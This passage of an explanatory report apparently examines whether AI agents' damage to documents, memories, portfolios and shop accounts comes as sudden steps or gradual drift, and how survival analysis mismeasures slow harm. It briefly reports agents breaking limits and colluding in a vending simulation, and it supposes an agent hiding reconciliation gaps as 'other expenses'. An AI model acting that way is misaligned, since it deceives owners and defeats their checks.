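The average scores fall smoothly, as if every edit damaged the document a little. To see whether individual documents declined this way, Laban and colleagues counted *critical failures*, single round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Runs with a critical failure | Average points lost in critical failures | Average points lost in smaller falls |
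|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.1% | 19.2 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.7% | 26.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | 55.2% | 26.4 | 6.3 |
| GPT 4.1 | 79.5% | 49.8 | 7.7 |

Critical failures accounted for 81% to 97% of the points lost, depending on the model. Nearly half of GPT 5.4's runs had none. In its other runs, documents lost an average of about 48 points to them. GPT 5.4's average loss of 28.5 points therefore combines documents that lost little with documents that lost about half their content.

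Laban and colleagues concluded that the models don't fail through "death by a thousand cuts". The scores support this, because smaller drops took about 3 to 8 points from each of the 19 models, and the models differed mainly in how often they made a large mistake and how much it destroyed.

These shares include falls that the document later recovered from. GPT 5.4's falls add up to 32.7 points, about 4 more than its net loss, so its scores must also have risen by about 4 points in total. Gradual decay accounts for only a small part of the net loss, from about 2 points if those rises reversed only small falls to about 6 if they reversed only large ones.

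Heavy damage to a document can still be hard to notice when content is wrong rather than missing. A ledger with fifty wrong amounts doesn't look shorter, as it would if fifty entries were missing. Missing content made up 70% to 73% of the damage among the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rest of the damage from those two models was wrong content.

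### How an average turns steps into a slope

The averages looked smooth because different documents suffered their large losses at different times. Suppose an agent edits 20 documents that each start at 100 points, and each document loses 40 points in a single bad edit and nothing otherwise. The bad edit happens at the first interaction for one document, at the second for another, and so on. The average then falls by 40/20 = 2 points at each interaction, so its graph is a straight line from 100 to 60, although no document declined gradually.

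Now suppose that all 20 documents lose 2 points at every interaction. The average is exactly the same, but the documents are not.

| After 10 interactions | One large step each | Gradual decline |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80 | 80 |
| Documents still at 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 80 |
| Largest fall in one interaction | 40 | 2 |

The same can happen with the customer database, which gains 5 wrong records a day without repair. At 250 other companies, the agents might make no small errors, but each might one day reformat telephone numbers in bulk and cut the last digit off 1,250 of them. If this happens at a different company each day, the average number of wrong records per company also grows by 5 a day, even though each company's database went wrong on a single day.

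### How to tell drift from hidden steps

When a document decays gradually, the harm builds up with no single event to find, and the owner has no obvious version to restore. An unnoticed step happens on a particular date, like the deletion of the backup in the first section, and comparing each version with the previous one would reveal it. The owner could then restore the last good version and redo the later work.

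The following procedure separates the two, provided the owner has kept dated versions:

1. Score every version of each document or database separately, without averaging across documents.
2. Score some versions twice to see how much the score varies by chance.
3. List the falls between neighbouring versions and calculate how much of the total damage the largest few account for.
4. Compare the largest falls with what steady drift would produce.
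5. Open the versions on either side of each large fall and look for the edit that caused it.
6. Repeat the calculation with other cut-offs and other intervals between versions.

For the customer database, step 4 is a short calculation. If faulty edits happen independently at an average of 5 a day, the daily number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent rare events. The chance of 20 or more in one day is about 1 in 3 million, and the chance of at least one such day in 250 is about 1 in 12,000. A day with 20 new wrong records therefore almost certainly has a cause other than steady drift, and a day with 1,250 certainly does.

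Scoring 250 daily versions may take too much work, even if the owner only checks a sample of records in each. The owner can instead start with the version from day 125, halfway through the period. If the bulk edit caused all 1,250 errors, that version contains either none of them or all of them, which shows which half the edit was in. The owner then checks the middle of that half and keeps halving, and about eight checks are enough to find the day. Under steady drift, each half contains about 625 new errors and each quarter about 312, so the search can't trace the errors to a single day.

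This search has to count new errors rather than the current stock of wrong records, because repair distorts the comparison. If 1% of wrong records are repaired daily, the expected stock grows by 357 in the first 125 days and by only 102 in the next 125. The agent hasn't changed, but the stock figures would suggest that something went wrong early on.

The cut-off in step 6 partly decides the answer. Under the 10-point rule, a document that loses 9 points in each of three round trips has lost 27 points without a critical failure. The size of the document also matters. The bulk edit damages only 1.25% of 100,000 records, so the 10-point rule would classify it as a small fall, but a cut-off based on the normal daily variation would catch it immediately.

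Comparing versions less often can make gradual decay look sudden. If someone compares only every tenth version, a document that loses 1 point per version seems to drop by 10 points at once. DELEGATE-52 can measure only every second interaction, so one drop may combine two smaller ones. Changing the interval helps to distinguish gradual decay from sudden drops, because doubling it roughly doubles the typical drop under steady decay but doesn't change the size of an isolated drop.

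The comparison also needs a suitable method. When Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to judge how similar pairs of documents were, its ratings explained less than 25% of the variation in the detailed scores for documents of about the same length. Language models tended to rate damaged documents too highly because these looked much like the originals. A program that compares individual fields is safer. *WordInferBench* (2026), a benchmark for editing Word documents, uses such a program. It scores the requested changes separately from the rest of the document, and the rest passes only if the program finds no differences in the parts it can check.

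Once the owner can detect hidden steps, software can stop them as they happen. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system for AI-drafted manuscripts that limits each edit to a small section, checks the result and restores the last good version if the check fails. In a stress test with planted faults, the score for preserving earlier work was 1.00 with the system and 0.00 without it. The check could recognise the types of fault planted, so the test doesn't show how well the system handles a model's own subtler mistakes.

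### Errors that no comparison of versions reveals

Some statements become false without being edited. Suppose a company's delivery time rises from three days to five, and an agent updates the number in the customer guide. Elsewhere, the guide still says that anything ordered on Monday will arrive before the weekend. That is no longer true, but someone comparing the two versions of the guide would see only the correct edit.

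*EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether language models find such sentences in scientific manuscripts. After one fact was changed, the best of five systems correctly updated about 70% of the difficult dependent statements, which express the fact indirectly or in free wording, and the weakest updated about 15%. If an agent updates a document every week and misses one or two such statements each time, the document can gradually fill with contradictions. This would be much closer to true drift than the large losses in DELEGATE-52. To find this drift, someone has to check whether the document agrees with itself and with the current facts.

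### Why Python files came through almost intact

Python was the only type of document in DELEGATE-52 that most models preserved. After 20 interactions, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98% on Python, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached this level in only 11 of the 52 types. The Python result seems to conflict with SlopCodeBench, in which agents' Python programs became steadily more tangled.

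In DELEGATE-52, the model only has to restore an existing program, whereas the decay in SlopCodeBench was in the design of the code that agents added. A model could reproduce a badly designed program perfectly ten times without making it any easier to extend.

The type of text also matters. Laban and colleagues analysed single round trips by GPT 5.2 and found that repetitive documents did modestly better and documents that read like ordinary prose did modestly worse. The average score was 97.3% for science and engineering files, 91.5% for structured records and 89.9% for everyday documents such as recipes, so a fixed format doesn't protect records on its own. Laban and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models perform best in fields where a program can check the answer, which is easier for code than for a recipe.

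### Errors that agents store and reuse

DELEGATE-52 gives the model a document and a fresh session each time. Many agents also keep a memory, a store of notes from earlier work that they consult in later tasks. Mistakes in these notes can spread just as a wrong company address does when an agent copies it from one customer record to another.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a cycle in which an agent retrieves a flawed record as an example, does worse on the new task as a result, and stores its output as another example. In a driving task, agents with such memories performed worse from early on than versions whose stored examples the researchers had replaced with correct ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) identifies a similar failure in which agents working with databases treat the results of earlier mistakes as true in later queries and plans.

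How quickly the errors grow depends partly on how long they remain. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports an experiment that planted errors in an agent's memory during long dialogues. 80% of the distorted records remained at the end. They raised the share of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the distorted record. Distortions raised failures by 10 points when another record or a saved image still supported the right answer, and by 68 points when nothing else did. An agent using a customer database that stores each telephone number only once has no such second source.

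Researchers know when a planted error entered an agent's memory, but a memory can also get worse without any clear mistake. Some agents condense their experience into general lessons and rewrite those lessons as new experience arrives. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that this can make agents worse at the same problems the lessons came from. The agents group unrelated cases together or make a lesson too general, and the next rewrite starts from the slightly distorted version. Forbidding agents to rewrite old lessons improved results by 6.8 points, and also hiding the old lessons while they wrote new ones improved results by 26.8 points. The larger gain suggests that much of the harm came from old lessons influencing new ones. This is the best evidence here for gradual drift, because the harm comes from the whole series of rewrites, even though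 each rewrite has a date.

Memory can lead an agent to fail even when the stored entries are correct, so an audit that only counts false entries would miss part of the harm. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved three times out of three without memory but failed with it. According to a language model acting as judge, the agent failed by following a stored item in 52% of these cases, but the item itself was wrong in only 20%. In many of the others, the agent applied a valid lesson where it didn't belong or misused it.

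Correcting the original entry may not be enough either. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) use the term *error reproduction* for a cycle in which a faulty lesson shapes an agent's work and the agent then derives the same lesson from that work. Similarly, if someone corrects a company address in one customer record but not in its copies, the agent can copy the wrong address back. Wang and colleagues propose storing what happened and how it turned out, and writing new guidance for each task instead of saving general lessons. This gave the highest overall success on new tasks among the memory designs they compared, although they acknowledge that the stored histories can still pass on errors indirectly.

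## Do AI agents let accounts and financial positions drift?

Money is easier to track than the quality of code or documents. A broker can value an investment account every evening, and a shopkeeper can count the cash and the stock, so in principle the owner can watch harm build up day by day. Drift goes unnoticed when nobody compares these figures with a target. An owner who reads that an account has grown to $1.04 million will probably be pleased and may not notice that it now holds 66% in shares instead of the intended 60%.

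Financial records also make it easier to trace a loss to the transactions that caused it. In the studies so far, agents lost money both through many small decisions and through a few large mistakes, and the mix depended heavily on the kind of work.

### A portfolio that drifts within its limits

Suppose an agent manages a $1 million account that should hold 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. A per-action check allows any trade that moves the proportion in shares by at most 0.5 percentage points, and the agent uses the full limit each time.

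| Trades | Proportion in shares if every trade favours shares | Typical distance from 60% if directions are random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5% | 0.5 points |
| 4 | 62% | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 65% | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 70% | 2.2 points |

After 20 trades in the same direction, the account is 10 points off target, although every trade passed the check. If share prices then fall by 30% while bond prices stay the same, the owner loses $210,000 instead of $180,000. If share prices rise by 30%, the owner gains an extra $30,000, which looks like the result of skillful trading.

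Price changes also alter the proportion held in shares, even without any trades. If shares in the original account rise by 20% and bonds don't change, the account holds 64.3% in shares. The agent's contribution to the drift is measured against the same account with no trades. Only the distance from 60% matters for judging the risk. Limiting that distance to 2 percentage points would have blocked the agent's fifth trade.

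### Do trading agents keep to their limits?

Trading agents may follow their risk rules at first, then gradually loosen them, especially after losses. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, looked for this pattern in 2,627 positions that four agents opened and closed between February and August 2026. Each position had a declared stop, a price at which the software would sell to limit the loss. The agents kept 97.5% of their gross loss within these stops and didn't declare riskier positions after losing money. The two main exceptions occurred at known times. One agent exceeded the limit of five open positions, and between 13 and 25 August a configuration setting switched off the software that carried out the stops.

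The study therefore found hardly any drift away from the rules, but one agent lost money while following them. It made 1,507 trades with an average return of −0.043% after fees. Buying and selling cost about 0.09% per trade, so the average before fees was slightly positive. The returns on its trades add up to −64.9 percentage points, but the account lost a smaller share than that because each trade used only part of the money. A stop can't prevent this kind of loss, because no single trade is bad enough to trigger it. An average so close to zero could also be bad luck. The researchers work for Hygentra AI, the company that built the agents, and only 18% of the positions involved real orders.

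Trading costs are perhaps the clearest case in finance of harm that builds up slowly, since every fee is small and correctly recorded. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of 18 studies, cites a test of the TradingAgents system on five stocks over one year. The Sharpe ratio (return relative to how much it fluctuates) was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found, in *OpenPM*, that costs depended mainly on trading volume.

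A much larger record shows the opposite pattern, in which a few positions caused most of the losses. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,400 positions that agents held with borrowed money, mostly in simulated accounts. An exchange liquidates, or closes, such a position when a loss has nearly used up the money behind it. The 205 liquidated positions made up 3.2% of the total and accounted for 74% of the gross loss.

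These losses resemble the critical failures in DELEGATE-52, but they didn't come from isolated bad decisions. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 hit agents that shared one combination of strategy and trading frequency and held only about 11% of the positions. The agents also took no account of how much prices were moving. The median position was five times the agent's own stake in both calm and turbulent markets. A typical hourly price movement would change the value of the stake by about 1.5% in the calmest sixth of cases and about 8.8% in the most turbulent sixth. Someone who checked only the ratio of position to stake would have missed this almost sixfold difference in risk.

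Like Naja and colleagues, Barton and colleagues studied their own company's product. Their simulation liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have and left out some trading costs.

In another of the company's systems, agents traded real money through 3,505 accounts for 21 days, and the accounts' holdings grew more alike. On a scale from 0 (no holdings in common) to 1 (the same holdings), the average overlap between two accounts rose from 0.304 to 0.473. As a result, a fall in one token's price would reduce the value of more accounts at once, but an inspector who looked at one account at a time could miss this. Some of the increase may come from the market's rules, which regularly removed the weakest of its 12 tokens and left the agents fewer to choose from.

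An account's final return would not reveal this drift. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) recommends publishing an agent's average proportion in stocks with every return. In one of its experiments, adding four risk rules to the prompt lowered that proportion by 28.1 percentage points, the maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) by 8.0 points, and the return by 7.5 points. The rules changed how much the agents invested but not what they bought. These are averages over only six pairs of runs, but they show how easily a difference in exposure can be mistaken for a difference in skill. Even the average proportion isn't enough to detect drift, because an account that moves steadily from 50% to 70% in stocks has the same average as one that stays at 60%.

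Cai and colleagues point out that many evaluations also describe a risk limit without enforcing it. Their system translates written mandates into limits that the whole portfolio must meet after each trade, which would stop the drift in the 60/40 example.

### Running a shop at a loss

A shopkeeper can lose money on every sale without breaking any rule. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees.

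Claudius handed out discount codes, gave items away and sold some products below cost. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers. Claudius then announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days. Suppose a drink costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3. With 25% off, the price is $2.25 and the shop loses 15 cents. Nobody would investigate a loss of 15 cents, but over a thousand such sales the shop would lose $150.

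The steepest fall in the shop's net value, however, came from a single purchase of metal cubes that Claudius then offered for less than it had paid. Discounts, gifts and low prices contributed to the rest, but Anthropic doesn't give a dollar figure for each cause. Some of the harm never entered the accounts. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

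The second phase used newer models and better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive denied more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. A report on discounts alone would have shown a large improvement, so the owner of such a shop should add up all discounts, free items, refunds and store credits.

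Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. But Anthropic changed several things at once, and employees were also growing tired of asking for deals, so the report can't show how much each change helped.

Andon Labs, the company that ran the project with Anthropic, has since opened its own businesses with AI managers. At its café in Stockholm, the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the staff put the agent's odd purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame". The shelf made some of the accumulated harm visible, which a list of separately approved orders would not have done.

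### Breakdowns that look like drift

Andon Labs also simulated a similar business in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and runs a vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. The researchers ran each model five times and measured its final net worth, including unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but its worst run ended with $476.

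Most of the failures began when the agent read that a delivery would come on a certain day and tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. When this failed, it often went off on a tangent instead of checking again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. In another, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them ran.

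After such a breakdown, the balance falls by $2 a day. The decline goes back to one misread delivery, though it looks like gradual drift on a graph. The owner could find the day it began by looking for when sales stopped.

The simulation also produced some slow losses. GPT-4o mini sold an average of 473 items, compared with the human's 344, but gained only $82 to the human's $344, partly because it set its prices too low. Three of its five runs also failed early, which pulled down the average. Even in its most successful run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products while unsold ones piled up in storage.

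Later versions of Vending-Bench report less about how an agent loses money. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the benchmark now lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, but its headline score is the bank balance at the end. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000. In a competitive version reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of $11,182. The two figures aren't directly comparable because competing machines take customers from each other. Neither figure shows whether an agent priced badly all year or had one disastrous month.

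Most of the newer business simulations listed in *AutoVend* (2026) also judge agents mainly by the accumulated result. *Business Arena* (2026), in which an agent runs an online shop, is more useful here because it traces gains and losses to the actions that caused them. The best model it tested did far worse than strategies designed by people.

Simulations and office shops are weak evidence about ordinary companies, because simulated customers follow a formula and Anthropic's employees were trying to trick Claudius, the agent running their office shop. Andon Labs also sells evaluations and runs AI-managed businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how people see such agents.

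### What reconciliation catches

Bookkeepers' standard method for finding drift is *reconciliation*, in which they compare the company's records with an independent source, such as a bank statement, and explain every difference.

Suppose a supplier invoices $500 a month but collects $540, and the agent records $500. If a bookkeeper reconciles the accounts on 31 January, the bank balance is $40 lower than the books. This gives the unnoticed overcharge a date and an amount, and narrows its cause to January's transactions. If nobody reconciles until 31 December, the difference is $480 and could come from anywhere in the year.

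An agent that treats matching totals as its goal can defeat this. It could enter the missing $40 as "other expenses" every month, and the books would balance while the company kept overpaying. To prevent this, the owner can require a document for every adjustment and keep a running total of those without one.

The start-up Penrose created *AccountingBench* (2025) to test whether models can keep a company's accounts in order month after month, using a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. As Lee explains in *AI In Accounting*, the models had to close the books, which involves checking that internal records match bank statements and what customers owe. Penrose, quoted by the trade publication ifa, found that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Their results got worse as the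 months went on.

The worsening balances alone don't show how much of the error came from many unreconciled entries and how much from a few large ones. Balances carry over, so a $10,000 mistake in February still makes the December balance wrong by $10,000. As with documents, only the size of each month's change would distinguish the two sources of error. Penrose has a commercial interest in automated accounting, and one company's books can't show how common either pattern is.

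A model's final report may not match its own bookkeeping. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* summarises FinBalance, a test in which models turned documents into entries and the entries into a balance sheet. The balance sheets they reported differed significantly from those calculated from their own entries. Software can prevent this by calculating the totals itself.

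Reconciliation finds recording errors, but not bad decisions that the agent recorded correctly. Claudius's books could have matched the bank to the cent while it sold drinks below cost, and a portfolio that has drifted to 70% shares can match the broker's statement exactly. To find this kind of drift, the owner has to compare the accounts with a profit margin or asset mix chosen in advance.

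## What goes wrong when survival analysis is applied to a harm with no event?

Survival analysis measures the time until an event, so it has nothing to measure when a harm happens at no particular moment. An analyst can still run the calculation, and the result can look reassuring.

Suppose 20 companies each have a customer database like the one in the first section, where the agent adds 5 wrong records a day and people correct 1% of the stock daily. For 250 days, nobody at any of the companies records an incident. The standard estimate of the survival curve, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies one factor for each time at which an event occurred:

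S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all event times up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of databases that had the event at that time, and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before it. Without events there are no factors to multiply, so the survival curve S(t) stays at 1, and all 20 databases are right-censored on day 250. By then, the expected number of wrong records in each database has grown from 0 to 459, or about 9,180 across all 20.

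More data would only make the result look more certain. When no event occurs in 5,000 database-days, the usual 95% upper limit for the event rate is about 3/5,000, or one event per 1,667 database-days. With 200 companies, the limit would be ten times lower, even though each database would be just as bad. The calculation is correct for recorded events and misleads only when people read it as a measure of harm.

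### Which requirements fail?

Survival analysis needs a defined event, a start time for each clock, a unit at risk of the event, and censoring unrelated to the risk. All four are hard to satisfy when harm builds up slowly.

An event is well defined if two people who read the same complete log would agree on whether it happened and when. They could not agree on such an event for a slowly worsening database. The analyst could choose the first wrong record, but at 5 errors a day, about 149 in 150 databases would have one by the end of the first day. The survival curve would drop almost to zero that day and would not describe the other 249 days. The analyst could instead choose the first complaint from staff, but that depends on how closely they look, so the same agent would seem worse at a company with careful staff.

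The starting time is hard to choose because thousands of actions contribute to the same harm. To measure how long an action takes to cause harm, the analyst would have to start a clock at that action and wait for its result. But the stock on day 250 comes from about 250,000 edits, and no edit has a separate harmful outcome to wait for. The analyst could instead start one clock per database on the day the company installs the agent. That works for a new database, but an older one already contains errors on that day. If the company later switches to a different model, the analyst must also decide whether to restart the clock.

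Survival analysis can measure how long an error lasts if the clock starts at the faulty edit. If 1% of the records that are still wrong are repaired each day, a wrong record stays wrong for 100 days on average, and about 37% are still wrong after 100 days. But the survival curve can't show whether a safeguard reduces the number of errors. If a safeguard halved the number of new errors, those that still occurred would last just as long, so the curve would be the same and the safeguard would seem useless. Studies that time how long lines of code last have the same limitation.

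The results also depend on which unit is followed over time. In 250 days the company has 250,000 edits, 100,000 records and one database. The database can have at most one first event, far too few for a survival curve. Records are the best candidate. If an auditor worked out from the log when each record first went wrong, a safeguard that halved the inflow of errors would correctly give a hazard ratio of 0.5. But the auditor would then have a dated list of every error and could count the errors per day instead. Errors that spread by copying would also make the records' risks depend on one another, which standard methods don't allow for.

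Code and investment accounts have no obvious equivalent of a record. If an agent shifts an account from 60% to 70% shares in 20 equal trades, the twentieth trade is no more faulty than the first. A programmer also cannot sort every function into "spoiled" and "unspoiled" when each change makes a function only slightly clumsier.

Finally, survival methods treat a unit that leaves the study as if it would have done about as well as those that stay. This fails when people stop using an agent because harm is building up, and the earlier they stop, the safer the agent appears. Suppose an analyst follows ten companies and counts the day a database reaches 400 wrong records as the event. In five companies the agent makes 8 errors a day, and in the other five it makes 2. If 1% of the wrong records are repaired each day, the first group would reach 400 on about day 69, while the second would level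 off at 200. On day 60, with about 361 wrong records each, the five worse-off companies switch their agents off. The analyst records them as censored, no database ever reaches 400, and the survival curve stays at 100%. If those companies had kept their agents running, the curve would have fallen to 50% within ten days.

### One safeguard, three results

The usual repair is to use a threshold crossing as the event. Engineers have long done this with wear. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, describe a "soft" failure, in which a product still works but its measured condition has passed a chosen limit. If D(t) is the amount of degradation at time t and D₀ is the limit, the failure time is

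T = min{t : D(t) ≥ D₀}

In one example, a laser counts as failed when it needs 10% more current than at the start to produce the same light. Time can be measured in units other than days, such as mileage for a tyre, and for an agent it could be the number of edits.

The failure date depends on where the analyst sets the threshold. Clark and colleagues warn that different thresholds on the same degradation paths can produce failure times with "wildly different properties". Suppose a safeguard halves the inflow of wrong records into the customer database from 5 a day to 2.5, and people still repair 1% of the stock daily. The expected stock with the safeguard is N(t) = 250(1 − e^(−0.01t)), so on every day the protected database has half as many wrong records as the unprotected one. An analyst who sees only threshold crossings would draw quite different conclusions about the safeguard depending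 on the threshold.

| Threshold | Crossed without the safeguard | Crossed with the safeguard | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong records | Day 51 | Day 161 | Delays the harm by 110 days |
| 300 wrong records | Day 92 | Never | Prevents the harm completely |
| 600 wrong records | Never | Never | None |

This happens because the two stocks level off, at 500 and 250. The result looks like a delay if the threshold is below 250, total prevention if it is between 250 and 500, and no difference if it is above 500. The result also depends on the study's length. If the study ended on day 100, the result would look like total prevention even with a threshold of 200.

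The method works much better when nobody repairs the faults. The stocks of wrong records would then grow at a constant rate, so halving the inflow would double the time to any threshold: from 40 to 80 days for 200 wrong records, from 60 to 120 for 300, and from 120 to 240 for 600. A threshold is therefore a reasonable summary of harm that grows steadily without repair, but a poor one for most databases and codebases, where people repair at least some of the faults.

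A hazard ratio doesn't solve the problem, because no single number from this analysis matches a safeguard that steadily removes half the stock. Suppose 100 companies use the safeguard, 100 don't, and the threshold is 200. Chance variation would spread the crossings of the unprotected databases over roughly days 40 to 65, when practically none of the protected ones would have crossed, so the ratio between the two hazards would be close to infinite. The protected databases would begin to cross in any number only after day 100. By then no unprotected ones would remain for comparison, so there would be no ratio.

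An analyst who tries several thresholds can also pick the most flattering result. In *Categorising continuous variables*, Altman (1991) criticised a study of cancer patients for deriving its cut-off from the same data it analysed. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer research, distinguishes this from a split at the median or another percentile fixed in advance, which introduces no bias. Fixing the threshold in advance would keep an analyst from choosing 300 because it makes the safeguard look perfect, but it wouldn't make 300 a better choice than 200 or 600.

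### What a crossing date leaves out

Even with a sensible threshold, the crossing can be dated only if someone inspects the records at the right time. Suppose both companies in the table set the threshold at 200 wrong records and date the crossing to the first inspection that finds at least that many.

| Inspections | Recorded without the safeguard | Recorded with the safeguard | Apparent delay |
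|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Day 51 | Day 161 | 110 days |
| Every 30 days | Day 60 | Day 180 | 120 days |
| Every 91 days | Day 91 | Day 182 | 91 days |
| Every 182 days | Day 182 | Day 182 | None |

If companies inspect twice a year, a safeguard that delays the threshold crossing by almost four months appears to have no effect. If the company with the safeguard also inspects more often than the company without it, the difference between their recorded crossing dates is partly due to how often each one inspects.

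Inspectors may also misjudge which side of the threshold a database is on. Few companies will check all 100,000 records. If they check a random 1,000, a database at the threshold of 200 wrong records will have two in the sample on average. If inspectors declare a crossing whenever they find at least two, a database with 100 wrong records will fail about 26% of inspections, and one with 400 will pass about 9%. With repeated inspections, an early false alarm becomes likely, and an analysis of first crossings would use its date as the date of the crossing.

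Repair is a further complication because it can bring a database back below the threshold. Clark and colleagues explain that engineers usually assume that degradation never decreases, which makes sense for a worn tyre but not for a database that staff can correct. Suppose staff at the unprotected company correct 100 extra records on day 60. The stock of wrong records falls from about 226 to 126 and passes 200 again on about day 82. An analysis of the first crossing records day 51 with or without the clean-up. Counting every crossing does not solve this, because the company that cleaned up would have two crossings and a company that did nothing would have one.

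Survival analysis also discards what happens after the crossing. Suppose another company's agent makes 3.9 errors a day and nobody repairs them. Its database reaches 200 wrong records on about day 51, just like the unprotected database in the table. By day 250, however, it has 975 wrong records, while the one in the table has 459. A survival analysis would treat the two as identical, although the database in the table is levelling off and the other is still gaining 3.9 wrong records a day. The same weakness appears in medical statistics, where *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* points out that an analyst who divides a measurement into only two groups can't detect a curved relationship.

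Replacing a number with "above" or "below" loses information even when the threshold is well placed. To derive the loss, suppose the stocks in many databases on a given day are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a safeguard lowers their average by a small amount δ.

1. In a comparison of averages, the effect is δ/σ standard deviations.
2. In a comparison of the shares above the median, the effect is a change of about 0.399 × δ/σ, because 0.399 is the height of the standard normal curve at its centre.
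3. A yes-or-no result with a 50% chance of "yes" has a standard deviation of 0.5. Relative to this noise, the effect is 0.399/0.5 = 0.798 times as large as in step 1.
4. The number of databases needed depends on the square of that figure, and 0.798² is 2/π, or about 0.64.

Sorting 100 databases into "above" and "below" provides about as much information as measuring 64 properly. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* similarly describes the loss as equivalent to discarding a third of the data. Medical statisticians usually discuss this loss for measurements that predict an outcome, such as a tumour marker, but the arithmetic is the same when the analyst splits the outcome itself.

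The loss grows quickly as the threshold moves away from the middle.

| Position of the threshold | Information kept | Databases needed to match 100 full measurements |
|---|---|---|
| At the median | 64% | 157 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 44% | 228 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 13% | 763 |

These figures apply to a check on a single day. Recording when each database crossed the threshold recovers some of the lost information. But thresholds for harm tend to be high, because people choose levels that seem alarming, and the loss is greatest when few databases reach them.

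### When a threshold is the right choice

Survival analysis has good solutions to some of these problems. Interval-censored methods let the analyst enter each crossing as a range between two inspections instead of a single date. If inspections were 182 days apart, both companies in the earlier example would be entered as "between day 0 and day 182". The analysis would then correctly show that the data aren't enough to tell which company crossed first, instead of suggesting that they crossed together. Other methods allow for repeated crossings or for companies that drop out for known reasons. None of these methods can recover how far a database went past the threshold, because the analyst has discarded that number.

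A simple threshold can also be more practical than a detailed model. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of a coronary care unit, defends cut-offs chosen in advance on clinical grounds when a dataset contains few outcome events. With so few events, a more flexible model might need assumptions that the data can't support. This argument is sensible for a small hospital study but weaker for agents, because an owner can usually measure the stock many times, and each measurement provides information even if no event has occurred.

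The best defence of treating a threshold crossing as the event is that crossing some thresholds changes what people may do or have to pay. A futures exchange may limit how many contracts one trader can hold. A loan agreement may let the bank demand repayment if the borrower's debt exceeds three times its annual earnings. Crossing either limit is a real event, however gradually the trader or borrower approached it.

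Suppose the company in the running example has promised a client that at least 99.7% of its 100,000 records will be correct, and must pay a penalty as soon as more than 300 are wrong. Without the safeguard, the company can expect to reach that limit on about day 92. With it, the expected number of wrong records levels off at 250. The actual number would typically be within about 16 of that, so a breach would be unlikely in any given month but possible over many years. "Prevents the harm completely" is therefore nearly right as a forecast of whether the company will have to pay in the first year, although it was misleading as a description of a safeguard that halves the number of wrong records. Altman's objection doesn't apply here, because the contract fixes the threshold before anyone has seen the data.

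Survival analysis is then the right tool for estimating how long companies stay within the limit, if there are enough comparable companies and they inspect often enough to tell a long time from a short one. It also works, without a threshold, for harm that comes as dated events. Examples from the earlier sections are the first failed test after a regression in *SWE-Milestone* and the forced closure of a trading position.

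Even when a threshold is real, crossing it determines only the consequences attached to it, such as a penalty. A company with 299 wrong records pays no penalty and one with 301 does, but they serve their customers about equally badly. If the agent's owner cares only about the penalty, the stock of wrong records may stay just below the limit for years. The company needs to estimate when the stock will cross the limit so that it can plan for the penalty, but it also needs to measure the stock itself to know how its customers are affected.

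### Do incident registers record slow harm?

Governments and researchers increasingly collect reports of AI incidents. These registers count events, so they have the same difficulty with slow harm as survival analysis does, although some definitions of an incident accommodate such harm more easily than others.

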